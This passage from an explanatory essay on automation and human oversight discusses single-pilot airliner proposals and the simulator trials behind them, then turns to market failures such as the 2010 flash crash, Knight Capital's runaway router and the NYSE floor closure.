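Changing when pilots do their other work may be easier than improving their attention. In US Airways' audits, crews who discussed the approach after starting their descent made 1.6 times as many errors in the rest of the flight as crews who discussed it beforehand. The timing of the discussion may not explain the whole difference, since crews who have it late may also be running late for other reasons. But moving it to the cruise adds no work, and the airline asked its pilots to do so.

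No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence". On Flight 447, one such strategy would have been to stabilise the aircraft before trying to diagnose the fault.

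Designers can also make takeovers easier. Automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A message to the Air France crew that their airspeed readings were unreliable would have made the failure obvious, and would have helped even a poorly trained crew.

### Traders and advisers

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Traders can usually stop an algorithm while they look for a fault, so being surprised or out of practice is less likely to be disastrous for them than for pilots. But a fund that stops halfway through selling its shares still owns the rest, and the trader needs to know what the algorithm has done before deciding what to do with them.

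Monitoring is at least as hard for traders as for pilots. Bainbridge pointed out that a person can't check each decision in real time when the computer decides faster and takes more into account. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which for a trader might mean watching the total position and the losses. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her paper to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person watches for mistakes. Robinhood customers who approve their agents' trades one by one are in this position. Someone who has approved 200 sensible trades may well approve the next without reading it, much as plant operators filled in their logs without noticing the numbers.

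Financial advisers are less exposed to these problems. They talk with clients all the time, so they stay in practice at the part of the job that software has not taken over. They also have more time to respond, since a client who wants to sell everything after a crash can wait an hour for a phone call. But an adviser who has not put together a portfolio for ten years may not notice when the software recommends a bad one. Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise automation relied on skills they had learned by doing the work themselves, and that later generations would not have them. The same would be true of a new adviser who has only ever explained a computer's portfolios.

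## Whether one airline pilot would be enough

In most of the takeovers described so far, the pilot who took control had a colleague in the next seat. European law requires two pilots on every airline jet and on turboprops with more than nine passenger seats. US rules also require at least two on large passenger and cargo aircraft, according to ALPA, the Air Line Pilots Association.

Two proposals would let airliners fly with fewer pilots. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Long-haul flights now often carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns sleeping, and eMCO would let some of these flights operate with two. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would put one pilot on a large airliner for the whole flight.

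Repealing the two-pilot rule would not be enough to let one pilot fly an airliner. A separate European standard requires the manufacturer to show that the minimum crew can handle the workload, including navigation, communication, avoiding other aircraft and making command decisions (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, 2025). Regulators already let one pilot fly some small aircraft, partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

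### What the second pilot does

The pilots divide the work and check each other's, and either can land the aircraft if the other collapses. Crews still missed 64% of their unintentional errors in the airline audits mentioned earlier, but a lone pilot would have nobody to help catch the other 36%.

The best evidence for keeping a second pilot comes from cases in which a pilot became incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989, which include 32 such cases on charter or similar flights. Those cases led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely every time.

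This comparison probably exaggerates the danger of flying alone, because a charter pilot who felt faint and recovered would not appear in accident data. But safe recoveries in all 51 cases are good evidence that a second pilot works as a backup. The true failure rate was probably no more than about 6%, by the rule of three.

Sudden, complete incapacitation is rare. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, put its probability at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65, presumably per hour of flight. For a lone pilot on a two-hour flight, the risk would be one in 500,000, ten times the current rate of fatal accidents. If every flight whose pilot was incapacitated crashed unless an automatic system landed it, the system would have to save 90% of those flights to keep the fatal accident rate from more than doubling.

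Milder problems are much more common. In a survey for the same research project, pilots reported noticing "subtle" incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, so many of these cases may have been ordinary tiredness.

### Removing the flight engineer

Airlines have reduced their crews before. The de Havilland Comet entered service in 1952 with four people in the cockpit, the Boeing 747-300 in 1983 with three and the Airbus A350 in 2015 with two, according to *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute.

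The flight engineer's job ended after a political fight in the United States. Around 1980, Boeing and Airbus were developing new airliners for two pilots, and the pilots' union ALPA wanted a third crew member on them. Opponents of the smaller crew predicted that two pilots would have too much to do, especially in an emergency, and too little time to look out for other aircraft. In 1981 a task force appointed by President Ronald Reagan concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new airliners. Airlines bought the new models and gradually retired the aircraft that needed an engineer.

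The accident rate fell over the following decades, as two-pilot aircraft took over nearly all airline flying. Engines, training and warning systems also improved over the same period, so the decline does not prove that flight engineers had added nothing. The 1998 industry study mentioned earlier raises the possibility that pilots who had never worked as flight engineers handled engine malfunctions worse. If removing flight engineers did reduce safety, other improvements more than made up for it.

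This history is a reason to doubt unions when they predict that a smaller crew will be dangerous. It is a weaker guide to flying with one pilot. Designers had automated most of the engineer's work, and the aircraft still carried two people who could fly it. Going from two pilots to one removes the only replacement on board. *Enhanced ground support*, a paper on NASA research, argues that crews have stayed at two largely because each pilot can make up for the other's mistakes and take over if the other is incapacitated.

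### One pilot in a Boeing 737

NASA and the FAA ran an experiment to measure what a second pilot contributes in today's cockpits, without adding any new automation. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes how 36 airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. Some flights were normal, and others included one of six failures, such as a fuel leak or unreliable airspeed readings.

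They compared three kinds of crew. Some flights had two pilots throughout, and some had only one. The rest had a reduced crew, in which the captain began by resting in his seat, unable to see or hear what was happening in the cockpit. He could not help until two minutes after the failure or after he was called back. Six crews of each kind flew the simulator for each of the three failures described here.

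One failure was a large hydraulic leak, which also disconnected the autopilot if the pilots were using the one on the failed side. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues found that two-pilot crews took an average of 0.9 minutes to start the correct checklist, while the other two groups took 2.9 and 3.4 minutes. Much of the reduced crews' delay came from the two-minute rule. The lone pilots were slow because they had to fly by hand while looking for the checklist.

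Two of the six lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode and descended almost 2,000 feet before he noticed. The other was reading checklists when the aircraft began its planned descent. For almost ten minutes he was neither flying by hand nor using the autopilot, and the aircraft descended 12,000 feet. He had permission to descend, and the aircraft happened to be well trimmed. All 18 crews landed safely.

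A mistake by one reduced crew shows how hard it is to resume work after a rest. When the captain returned, the first officer had the checklist open on his lap but did not say how far he had got. The captain started too far down the list and skipped two items, including turning off an overheating pump that could have caught fire.

In another test, the shaft that drives one of the aircraft's two generators broke, setting off a confusing mixture of warning lights. The most important checklist was the one for disconnecting the broken drive before it could cause more damage. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues found that four of the six two-pilot crews used it, as did two of the six crews in each of the other two groups. With so few crews, this is weak evidence that crew size matters. If it made no difference, two-pilot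 crews would still account for at least four of the eight successes about 20% of the time.

The hardest failure cut off both generators, leaving the pilots with no autopilot and a battery that could power the main instruments for as little as 30 minutes. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* that all six lone pilots turned back towards Denver, where there were thunderstorms, without asking about better weather elsewhere. Three of the two-pilot crews diverted to Grand Junction, where the skies were much clearer. The gap might have been wider if controllers had not failed to mention Grand Junction on two early runs when they should have. Those runs presumably involved two-pilot crews, since none of the lone pilots had asked about the weather.

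Two aircraft then ran off the side of the runway at high speed but got back onto it before stopping. One was flown by a lone pilot who had forgotten to extend the flaps and landed at 200 knots, about 60 knots too fast. The other had a reduced crew. The two-pilot crews all stayed on the runway, but every crew's approach was unstable at some point below 1,000 feet, and none managed the cabin pressure well.

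| Result | Two pilots | One resting at first | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive shaft failure: used the most important checklist | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Drive shaft failure: lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Generator failure: diverted to Grand Junction | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Generator failure: ran off the runway | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Werfelman quotes the overall research paper as finding that all the pilots were able to land safely, which overstates the result because two crews left the runway. Pilots rated flying alone as unacceptably unsafe even on normal flights, but concern about what smaller crews would mean for their jobs may have influenced their ratings. Their performance in the simulator is better evidence, and it mostly favours two pilots.

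The experiment shows that an airline could not safely remove one pilot from a 737-800 without changing anything else, which nobody is seriously proposing. The 737-800 is also an old design without the central alerting system and electronic checklists that help crews diagnose faults in newer airliners. The researchers saw some benefit in letting one pilot rest, provided a system could reliably detect when the other was incapacitated.

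### The European trials

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) and single-pilot operations (SiPO) after aircraft manufacturers approached it about smaller crews. Dutch and German research centres carried out most of the work, which included two simulator trials. The manufacturers planned for one pilot to fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time.

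In September 2024, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit soon after the start, and the first officer had to deal with a problem alone. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the two scenarios. In one, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critical, while the weather closed the nearest suitable airport. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated, and a second failed as the captain returned.

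The captains had not actually been asleep. They waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and researchers brought them back two or three minutes after the first officer called. They were then supposed to sit and watch for 15 minutes, to represent the time they would need to recover from sleep. Five of the nine started helping before the 15 minutes were up in the medical scenario, and six did in the hydraulic one. A captain who had been asleep might have waited longer, or might have joined in while still too groggy to notice his own mistakes.

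The first officers handled the failures reasonably well. Three rated the mental workload of the hydraulic failure between 8 and 10 out of 10, while another rated it close to zero. Several pilots thought an older aircraft would have been much harder to manage alone. The A350's autopilot kept working after both hydraulic systems failed, which the researchers considered essential for a pilot flying alone.

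Decisions were a bigger problem than workload. One first officer chose to divert to an airport without realising that it had closed, and discovered his mistake only when he explained the plan to the captain. But the captain of another crew made the same mistake after returning to the cockpit, so having two pilots there does not always prevent it. Some first officers did not want to choose an airport without the captain, so they lost time waiting for him. They also said they would be reluctant to wake a captain for something that might be trivial.

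A separate trial in an Airbus A320 simulator, described in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), tested pilots who had really been asleep. The researchers planned to have ten crews fly twice each, but they had trouble recruiting pilots and tested only five crews, once each. The pilots arrived at three in the morning. At 6:30 the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit, wearing electrodes to record his sleep, and the captain flew on alone.

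For three crews, the destination airport closed 67 minutes into the rest period, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two crews, the first officer rested for the full 150 minutes, and the engine fire came 40 minutes after that, when the first officer was fully awake. The crews with a recently woken first officer were no slower to carry out the fire procedure. But one of those three first officers felt unfit to help, and his captain had to do everything himself.

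With five crews, this trial could hardly have detected a difference. Even if all three recently woken crews had been slower than the other two, that order would occur by chance one time in ten. The result is therefore very weak evidence that waking up suddenly does no harm. Earlier research cited in the final report by Rutten and colleagues found that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

The effect on the captains may matter more. They were more tired and bored while flying alone than before or after, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. A rest period meant to refresh one pilot could therefore end with both impaired. The early start probably made the captains more tired, but long-haul crews do fly through the night.

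The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours while the other rested, but healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average. Losing cabin pressure is more dangerous. At 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 seconds before becoming too confused to act, and in that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

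### Equal safety not demonstrated

In June 2025, the researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety between extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) and normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". Their report on single-pilot operations (SiPO) also listed major problems that manufacturers would have to solve first, including pilot incapacitation and the loss of cross-checking between pilots.

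The study did not find that smaller crews are less safe. It did not estimate how many more accidents eMCO would cause, and its simulator trials were too small to do so. Manufacturers told the researchers that they would install systems on the future aircraft to monitor the pilot and help with briefings, but gave no details, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

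In some respects, however, the evidence does suggest that one pilot would be less safe than two. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The European researchers found no equipment that could detect this as reliably. A camera may detect closed eyes, but a colleague can also notice sweating or an odd remark, and ask what is wrong. The researchers also found no adequate replacement for cross-checking, except perhaps for a few predictable tasks.

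European guidance already allows one pilot to fly alone while the other naps in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then takes 20 minutes to wake up properly. Records of these naps could show how often the pilot flying needed help and how quickly it came. They would be less useful for judging the second or third hour alone, when fatigue and boredom are likely to be worst.

The European result counts against eMCO because regulators expect manufacturers to show that it is safe. If opponents had to show that it was dangerous, they would probably fail too. Putting the burden on manufacturers seems right when hundreds of people are on board and the existing system has such a good record. It also gives manufacturers a good reason to disclose more about their systems, since regulators can't approve a safeguard without knowing how it works.

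### Autoland and help from the ground

Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which some small aircraft already carry, is the most developed replacement for an incapacitated pilot. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can engage by itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there and lands.

The system handled its first real emergency in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. It engaged automatically. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they chose to leave the system on, and it landed the aircraft near Denver.

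This was an impressive demonstration of automatic landing, but a poor test of whether the system can recognise incapacitation, because nobody was incapacitated. The system engaged while the pilots could still fly, which did no harm here. In an airliner, software that wrongly took control from a healthy pilot could cause an accident, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Pilots would need an easy way to overrule the software that an incapacitated pilot slumped over the controls could not trigger.

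A large airliner would also need help much sooner if its only pilot collapsed during take-off or landing. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the collapse would have to be detected almost instantly, and that the aircraft would need to be able to complete or abandon a take-off, find an airport and land by itself. Making an airliner safe with one pilot would therefore require nearly all the technology needed to fly it without a pilot.

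The remaining pilot would mainly be there to make decisions in unforeseen situations, which is the strongest reason to have a pilot at all. But having only one would make Bainbridge's problem worse. The pilot would spend most of the flight watching automation that rarely failed, without a colleague to talk to, and might then have to make a difficult decision with no warning.

Someone on the ground could take over part of the second pilot's job. Johnson writes in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* that NASA began studying this in 2012. Under the plan in *Enhanced ground support*, automation would do much of the checking, ground staff would help the pilot assess anything unusual, and a pilot on the ground could act as first officer when the workload was high.

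An airline would save little by giving every flight its own ground pilot, since it would still need two pilots per flight, and they would find it harder to communicate. Each ground pilot therefore has to cover several flights. Suppose one covers ten flights, each of which needs help 1% of the time. If their problems are unrelated, two or more flights will need help at once only about 0.4% of the time. But problems are often related, since a storm that closes a major airport can affect all ten flights. The airline would have to employ enough ground pilots for the worst days.

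Ground pilots could suffer from boredom and sudden surges of work, as pilots in the air can. They would also know less about the flight, like the Air France captain who returned to the cockpit when the aircraft was already falling.

The radio link to a ground pilot adds dangers. If the ground pilot can only give advice, losing the link leaves the pilot on board without help. If the ground pilot can take control, an attacker who breaks into the link might be able to do the same. *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, a NASA paper, examines how the hazards change with the amount of authority given to the ground. A ground pilot who can take over when the pilot on board collapses needs a more secure link than one who can only give advice.

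Airlines could instead train a flight attendant as a backup pilot. That person would be on board and need no radio link, but would have to keep practising a job they almost never did. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew, so an airline would have to add someone, which would reduce the saving.

### Manufacturers, unions and the timetable

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage the cruise, and that new equipment can address the remaining risks. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus listed aims such as detecting drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit and giving pilots more help with failures. According to Harris, most major aircraft manufacturers were working on single-pilot aircraft by 2023.

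Manufacturers have a commercial interest in smaller crews, because airlines would pay more for an aircraft that needed fewer pilots. ATI adds that a possible shortage of pilots had become a major motive by 2019. A shortage would make smaller crews more useful to airlines, but not safer. Manufacturers also have a strong interest in avoiding crashes, but Boeing still made mistaken assumptions about pilots on the 737 MAX.

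ALPA argues that both eMCO and SiPO would create an unacceptable risk. Its magazine, Air Line Pilot (2022), quotes Joe DePete, then the union's president, as saying that no computer or remote pilot can match the "dedication" of a pilot on board. Dedication is hard to measure, and the simulator experiments didn't test it. The union's better argument is that two-pilot crews have a long safety record, while nobody has shown that the proposed replacements work.

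ALPA also cites the Hudson River ditching and a 2018 Southwest Airlines flight on which debris from a failed engine broke a cabin window. As with the FedEx crew at Austin, there is no evidence of how one pilot with better equipment would have done in either case. The NASA and FAA experiment, which the union also cites, is stronger evidence, as long as the claim is about today's cockpits.

Some unions worry that regulators will approve one pilot for small aircraft and then extend the permission to large ones. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) discusses how electric air taxis might affect the debate and argues that different environments need different rules. Pilots' jobs, their safety and their unions' bargaining power all depend on the outcome. The European study is useful partly because public money paid for it, so neither side controlled its conclusions.

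For now, the unions have what they want. EASA accepted that the study had not sufficiently shown eMCO or SiPO to be as safe as current cockpits, and said it would need further research and new technology before exploring whether either is feasible. Its 2025 safety plan concentrates on developing advanced cockpit systems for flights that still have two pilots. EASA will consider smaller crews only if those systems prove valuable on those flights, and its statement gives no date for either proposal.

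This order makes sense for a system that detects incapacitation. Airlines could run it on ordinary flights and compare its alarms with what the other pilot noticed, without relying on it. But two-pilot flights cannot show how well a person stays alert after two hours alone, or how a pilot reacts when nobody is there to question a bad decision. To answer those questions, researchers will need much larger simulator trials than the European ones, with pilots who have really been asleep and with the equipment that manufacturers intend to install.

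## Human traders and supervisors when markets malfunction

An exchange can stop trading when its automation fails, whereas a pilot has to keep flying. A halt prevents investors from selling, but it doesn't put anyone's life at risk. Market supervisors therefore seldom need to take over and trade by hand. They need trading to stop before losses become serious, and then they have to find the fault and decide when to restart.

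### How trading stops

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. The broadest one in the United States normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% below its previous close. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. In March 2020, market falls triggered the 7% halt on four days.

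Another circuit breaker covers single stocks. If a price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes and resumes with an auction. Computers start both kinds of halt because nobody could judge in time whether thousands of stock prices looked wrong. Human judgement is more useful at the reopening, when the auction has to produce a price at which people will trade again. On the NYSE, a designated market maker can run that auction by hand.

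A kill switch cancels one firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones while other firms keep trading. A supervisor can press it, or software can trigger it when the firm's position passes a preset limit. Supervisors have reason to hesitate, because the alarm may be false and pressing the switch can leave clients' orders partly filled.

Exchanges can also cancel completed trades if the price was obviously wrong. A person usually has to decide this, and has time to do so. But a trader who bought shares at an absurdly low price may have sold them before the cancellation, and would then owe shares she doesn't have. Exchanges therefore publish rules on how far off a price must be for a trade to be cancelled, which leaves their officials limited discretion.

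### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones industrial average fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, CNNMoney (2010) reported. Traders were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator.

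The firm wanted to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm's trader could have managed the sale personally or sold the contracts as a block. Instead, the trader chose an algorithm that sold contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

That rule works well if high volume means there are many buyers. But the early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they soon began selling the contracts to each other. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If trading firms pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, even though no more investors want to own them. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. When the same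 firm made a sale at least as large in the previous 12 months, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time.

According to a joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the fall in the E-Mini ended after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on anyone finding it and switching it off. Other firms' computers had time to place new orders during the pause, though a person could hardly have read a warning in that time.

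Individual stocks took longer to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their software to stop if prices moved too fast. When it stopped, their staff had to decide whether it was safe to resume. Some traded by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of their stocks. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. The NYSE slowed automatic trading in the fastest-moving stocks so that people on its floor could look for buyers, but this was much less useful because orders could go to other exchanges, which kept trading those stocks.

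People were most useful after prices had recovered. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash, and regulators introduced the automatic pauses for single stocks. A person could have prevented some of the damage by giving the algorithm a price limit. That might not have been enough, since Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty.

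### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The details are in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The software was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares bought so far, so that it could detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code.

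In July 2012 Knight installed new code on its order router for a programme the NYSE was about to start. The new code reused an order marker that had formerly activated older code. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on August 1, seven of Knight's eight servers worked correctly. The eighth ran old code that no longer counted the shares already traded, so it kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. After about 45 minutes, Knight had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold $3.15 billion in others. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to close out most of its remaining positions at a loss.

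Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that could have helped them notice the fault. The emails named the router and the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly trace them. The technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old code as well.

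Like the Air France crew, the Knight staff tried to diagnose a fault before stabilising the system. But Knight's staff could have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards. They had no instructions about when to disconnect it, and the SEC concluded that they needed them.

An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account, but exceeding it didn't block any orders. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Price-based circuit breakers were a poor substitute, because most of the 154 stocks didn't move by as much as 10%.

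The SEC thought Knight could have prevented the whole episode with a simple double-check of the installation several days earlier. A second person could have done this much as one pilot cross-checks another, but with no time pressure. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Managers fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

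### The floor closure as an experiment

The flash crash and the Knight failure show what supervisors can do about runaway software, but little about the traders on the NYSE floor. The best evidence on those traders comes from the floor's closure on March 23, 2020. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) studied the closure using the comparison with Nasdaq described earlier, a method called difference-in-differences.

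NYSE-listed stocks are the treated group, and similar Nasdaq-listed stocks are the controls. The estimated effect is

(NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

Suppose the gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, rises from 5 to 9 cents for the NYSE stocks and from 5 to 8 cents for the Nasdaq stocks. The pandemic then accounts for 3 cents of the NYSE increase, and the closure for the other cent. The researchers had to match the stocks carefully because the NYSE lists more banks and oil companies, which the pandemic hit harder than technology companies.

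Besides the 2–6% rise in pricing errors, they found that spreads on NYSE stocks widened by 11% relative to the controls, as Money (2023) reported. That would turn a 2-cent spread into 2.22 cents. A buyer typically pays about half the spread, so on a purchase of 100 shares the spread would cost $1.11 instead of $1. A fund buying a million shares would pay an extra $1,100, or more if its order also moved the price. Roesch told Money that the loss of the floor mattered most to people who trade often or in large amounts.

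In a 2020 draft quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, researchers divided the day into half-hours and found that the effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when pricing is least routine. This fits the idea that people contribute most to the complicated parts of the job.

The NYSE reopened its floor in two stages. On May 26 about 80 floor brokers returned, a quarter of the usual number, while the designated market makers kept working remotely. On June 17 some of the market makers returned and could run auctions by hand. Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020) reported that they were not allowed to accept spoken bids and offers.

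The two-stage reopening lets researchers separate explanations that the closure had mixed together. The first stage brought back the brokers and their D-Orders, the late closing orders that only they can enter. The second put brokers and market makers in the same room again. If the floor's whole value lay in D-Orders, the second stage should have added little. Brogaard and colleagues concluded that people meeting in person share valuable information that algorithms lack. The reopenings also help rule out the pandemic as the cause, since there is no reason it would have affected NYSE stocks differently on those two dates.

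Roesch's second reason, given in the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023), is that clients can give a broker some latitude in how to trade. For example, a broker who hears that a large seller is about to appear can wait, whereas an algorithm can wait only in response to signals its designers have given it.

### Studies that point the other way

Hu and Murphy (2020) found in *Vestigial Tails?* that the NYSE's closing auctions improved during the same closure. Before each auction, the exchange publishes the price and volume that the orders received so far would produce. The volume shown at 3:55 p.m. was 56% of the final total with the floor open and 84% with it closed. The published price was also about 31% closer to the final price during the closure. These changes were relative to Nasdaq, and they disappeared when the floor reopened.

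Their explanation is that D-Orders leave other investors uninformed. At the time, the exchange did not include these late orders in its published information until 3:55, and floor brokers can also cancel them. In data from 2011 to 2018, Hu and Murphy also found that about two-thirds of the price change in an NYSE closing auction reversed by the next morning, compared with a third on Nasdaq. A large reversal suggests that the closing price was wrong. The exchange charges more for D-Orders, which earned it an estimated $52 million to $101 million extra in 2018, so it has a reason to keep them whether or not they improve prices.

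Both studies could be right, since people on the floor may improve trading by exchanging information while an order type reserved for them makes the auction less predictable. Hu and Murphy suggest that the privileges at the close may partly subsidise market-making firms, which must offer narrow spreads during the day. But Roesch has said that auction quality also fell during the closure, so the two teams seem to disagree about the auctions.

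Nasdaq's chief economist, Mackintosh (2020), made a broader case against the floor in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* He compared large companies on Nasdaq and the NYSE in March 2020 and found narrower spreads on Nasdaq, whether the NYSE floor was open or closed. This is weak evidence about the floor, because the companies on the two exchanges differ in other ways. The change in the gap when the floor closed is better evidence of the floor's effect.

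Near the end of the trading day, Nasdaq's spreads were 13% lower than NYSE's while the NYSE floor was in use and 25% lower after the floor was shut down. NYSE spreads therefore rose by about 16% relative to Nasdaq's, which suggests that the floor helped to narrow them. Near the opening, Nasdaq's advantage shrank from 48% to 38%, so NYSE spreads fell by about 16% relative to Nasdaq's, which suggests the opposite. Neither change is strong evidence, because Mackintosh had little more than a week of data after the shutdown, from one of the most volatile months in the market's history.

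The NYSE has an interest in its trading floor, and its own study found that trading conditions worsened after the floor closed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) describes how the exchange's researchers compared the month before the closure with the first few weeks after it. Spreads widened, and the amount available to trade in the last half-hour fell. But prices were crashing in the first period and recovering in the second, so the comparison can't isolate the floor's effect.

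Independent researchers have partly confirmed the main finding. Chung and Chuwonganant (2023), in *COVID-19 pandemic and the stock market*, also found that the closure made NYSE stocks harder to trade and their prices less efficient. But Cox and Woods (2021), in *COVID-19 and market structure dynamics*, found that algorithmic trading also fell during the closure, while traders hid more of their orders from public view. The algorithms that stayed appeared to improve the market. If algorithms withdrew more from NYSE stocks than from comparable Nasdaq ones, their withdrawal could explain some of the damage that Brogaard and colleagues attribute to the absence of floor traders.

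### Whether investors left

There was little early sign that investors who valued the floor took their business elsewhere when it closed. SIFMA's *NYSE Goes All Electronic* (2020) reported that the NYSE group's share of US trading fell by 1.6 percentage points between January 2 and April 29, which SIFMA, a trade group, didn't consider significant.

The NYSE group's share of trading fell from 24.3% in the first quarter to 21.8% in the second. Most of the drop came from trading moving off exchanges rather than to rival exchanges. SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020) reports that off-exchange trading rose from 37.6% to 41.8% of the total. The group's share of on-exchange trading fell less, from about 38.9% to 37.5%.

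However, market share is a weak test of the floor's value. SIFMA estimated that people were directly involved in only 1% to 2% of US stock trading, so losing all of that business would barely have changed the NYSE's market share. Investors who wanted the official closing price of an NYSE stock also had to use the NYSE's auction, with or without a floor.

The first days after the reopening are better evidence of how many people the floor needs. D-Orders averaged 32.9% of the closing auction before the closure. They made up 19.1% on May 26, with a quarter of the brokers back, and 30% the next day, according to the NYSE. Clients clearly wanted the order type, but a much smaller staff could handle enough of it to reach nearly its usual share of the auction. The brokers who stayed at home may still have been useful in other ways, such as finding buyers for large blocks of shares.

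### Rare failures or everyday information

Brogaard and colleagues found the largest effects of floor trading in the opening and closing auctions, which take place every trading day. Their result supports keeping people because they exchange useful information in ordinary trading. This is valuable even if no machine breaks down and customers don't feel reassured. The floor studies are often taken instead as proof that markets need people in an emergency.

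The closure showed that the exchange could run without a floor in a crisis. McCrank (2020), in *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, reported that none of the exchange operators had a major technical failure, despite record volumes. But the floor was fully closed for only 44 trading days. By the rule of three, even a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above about one day in 15, and serious failures are much rarer than that.

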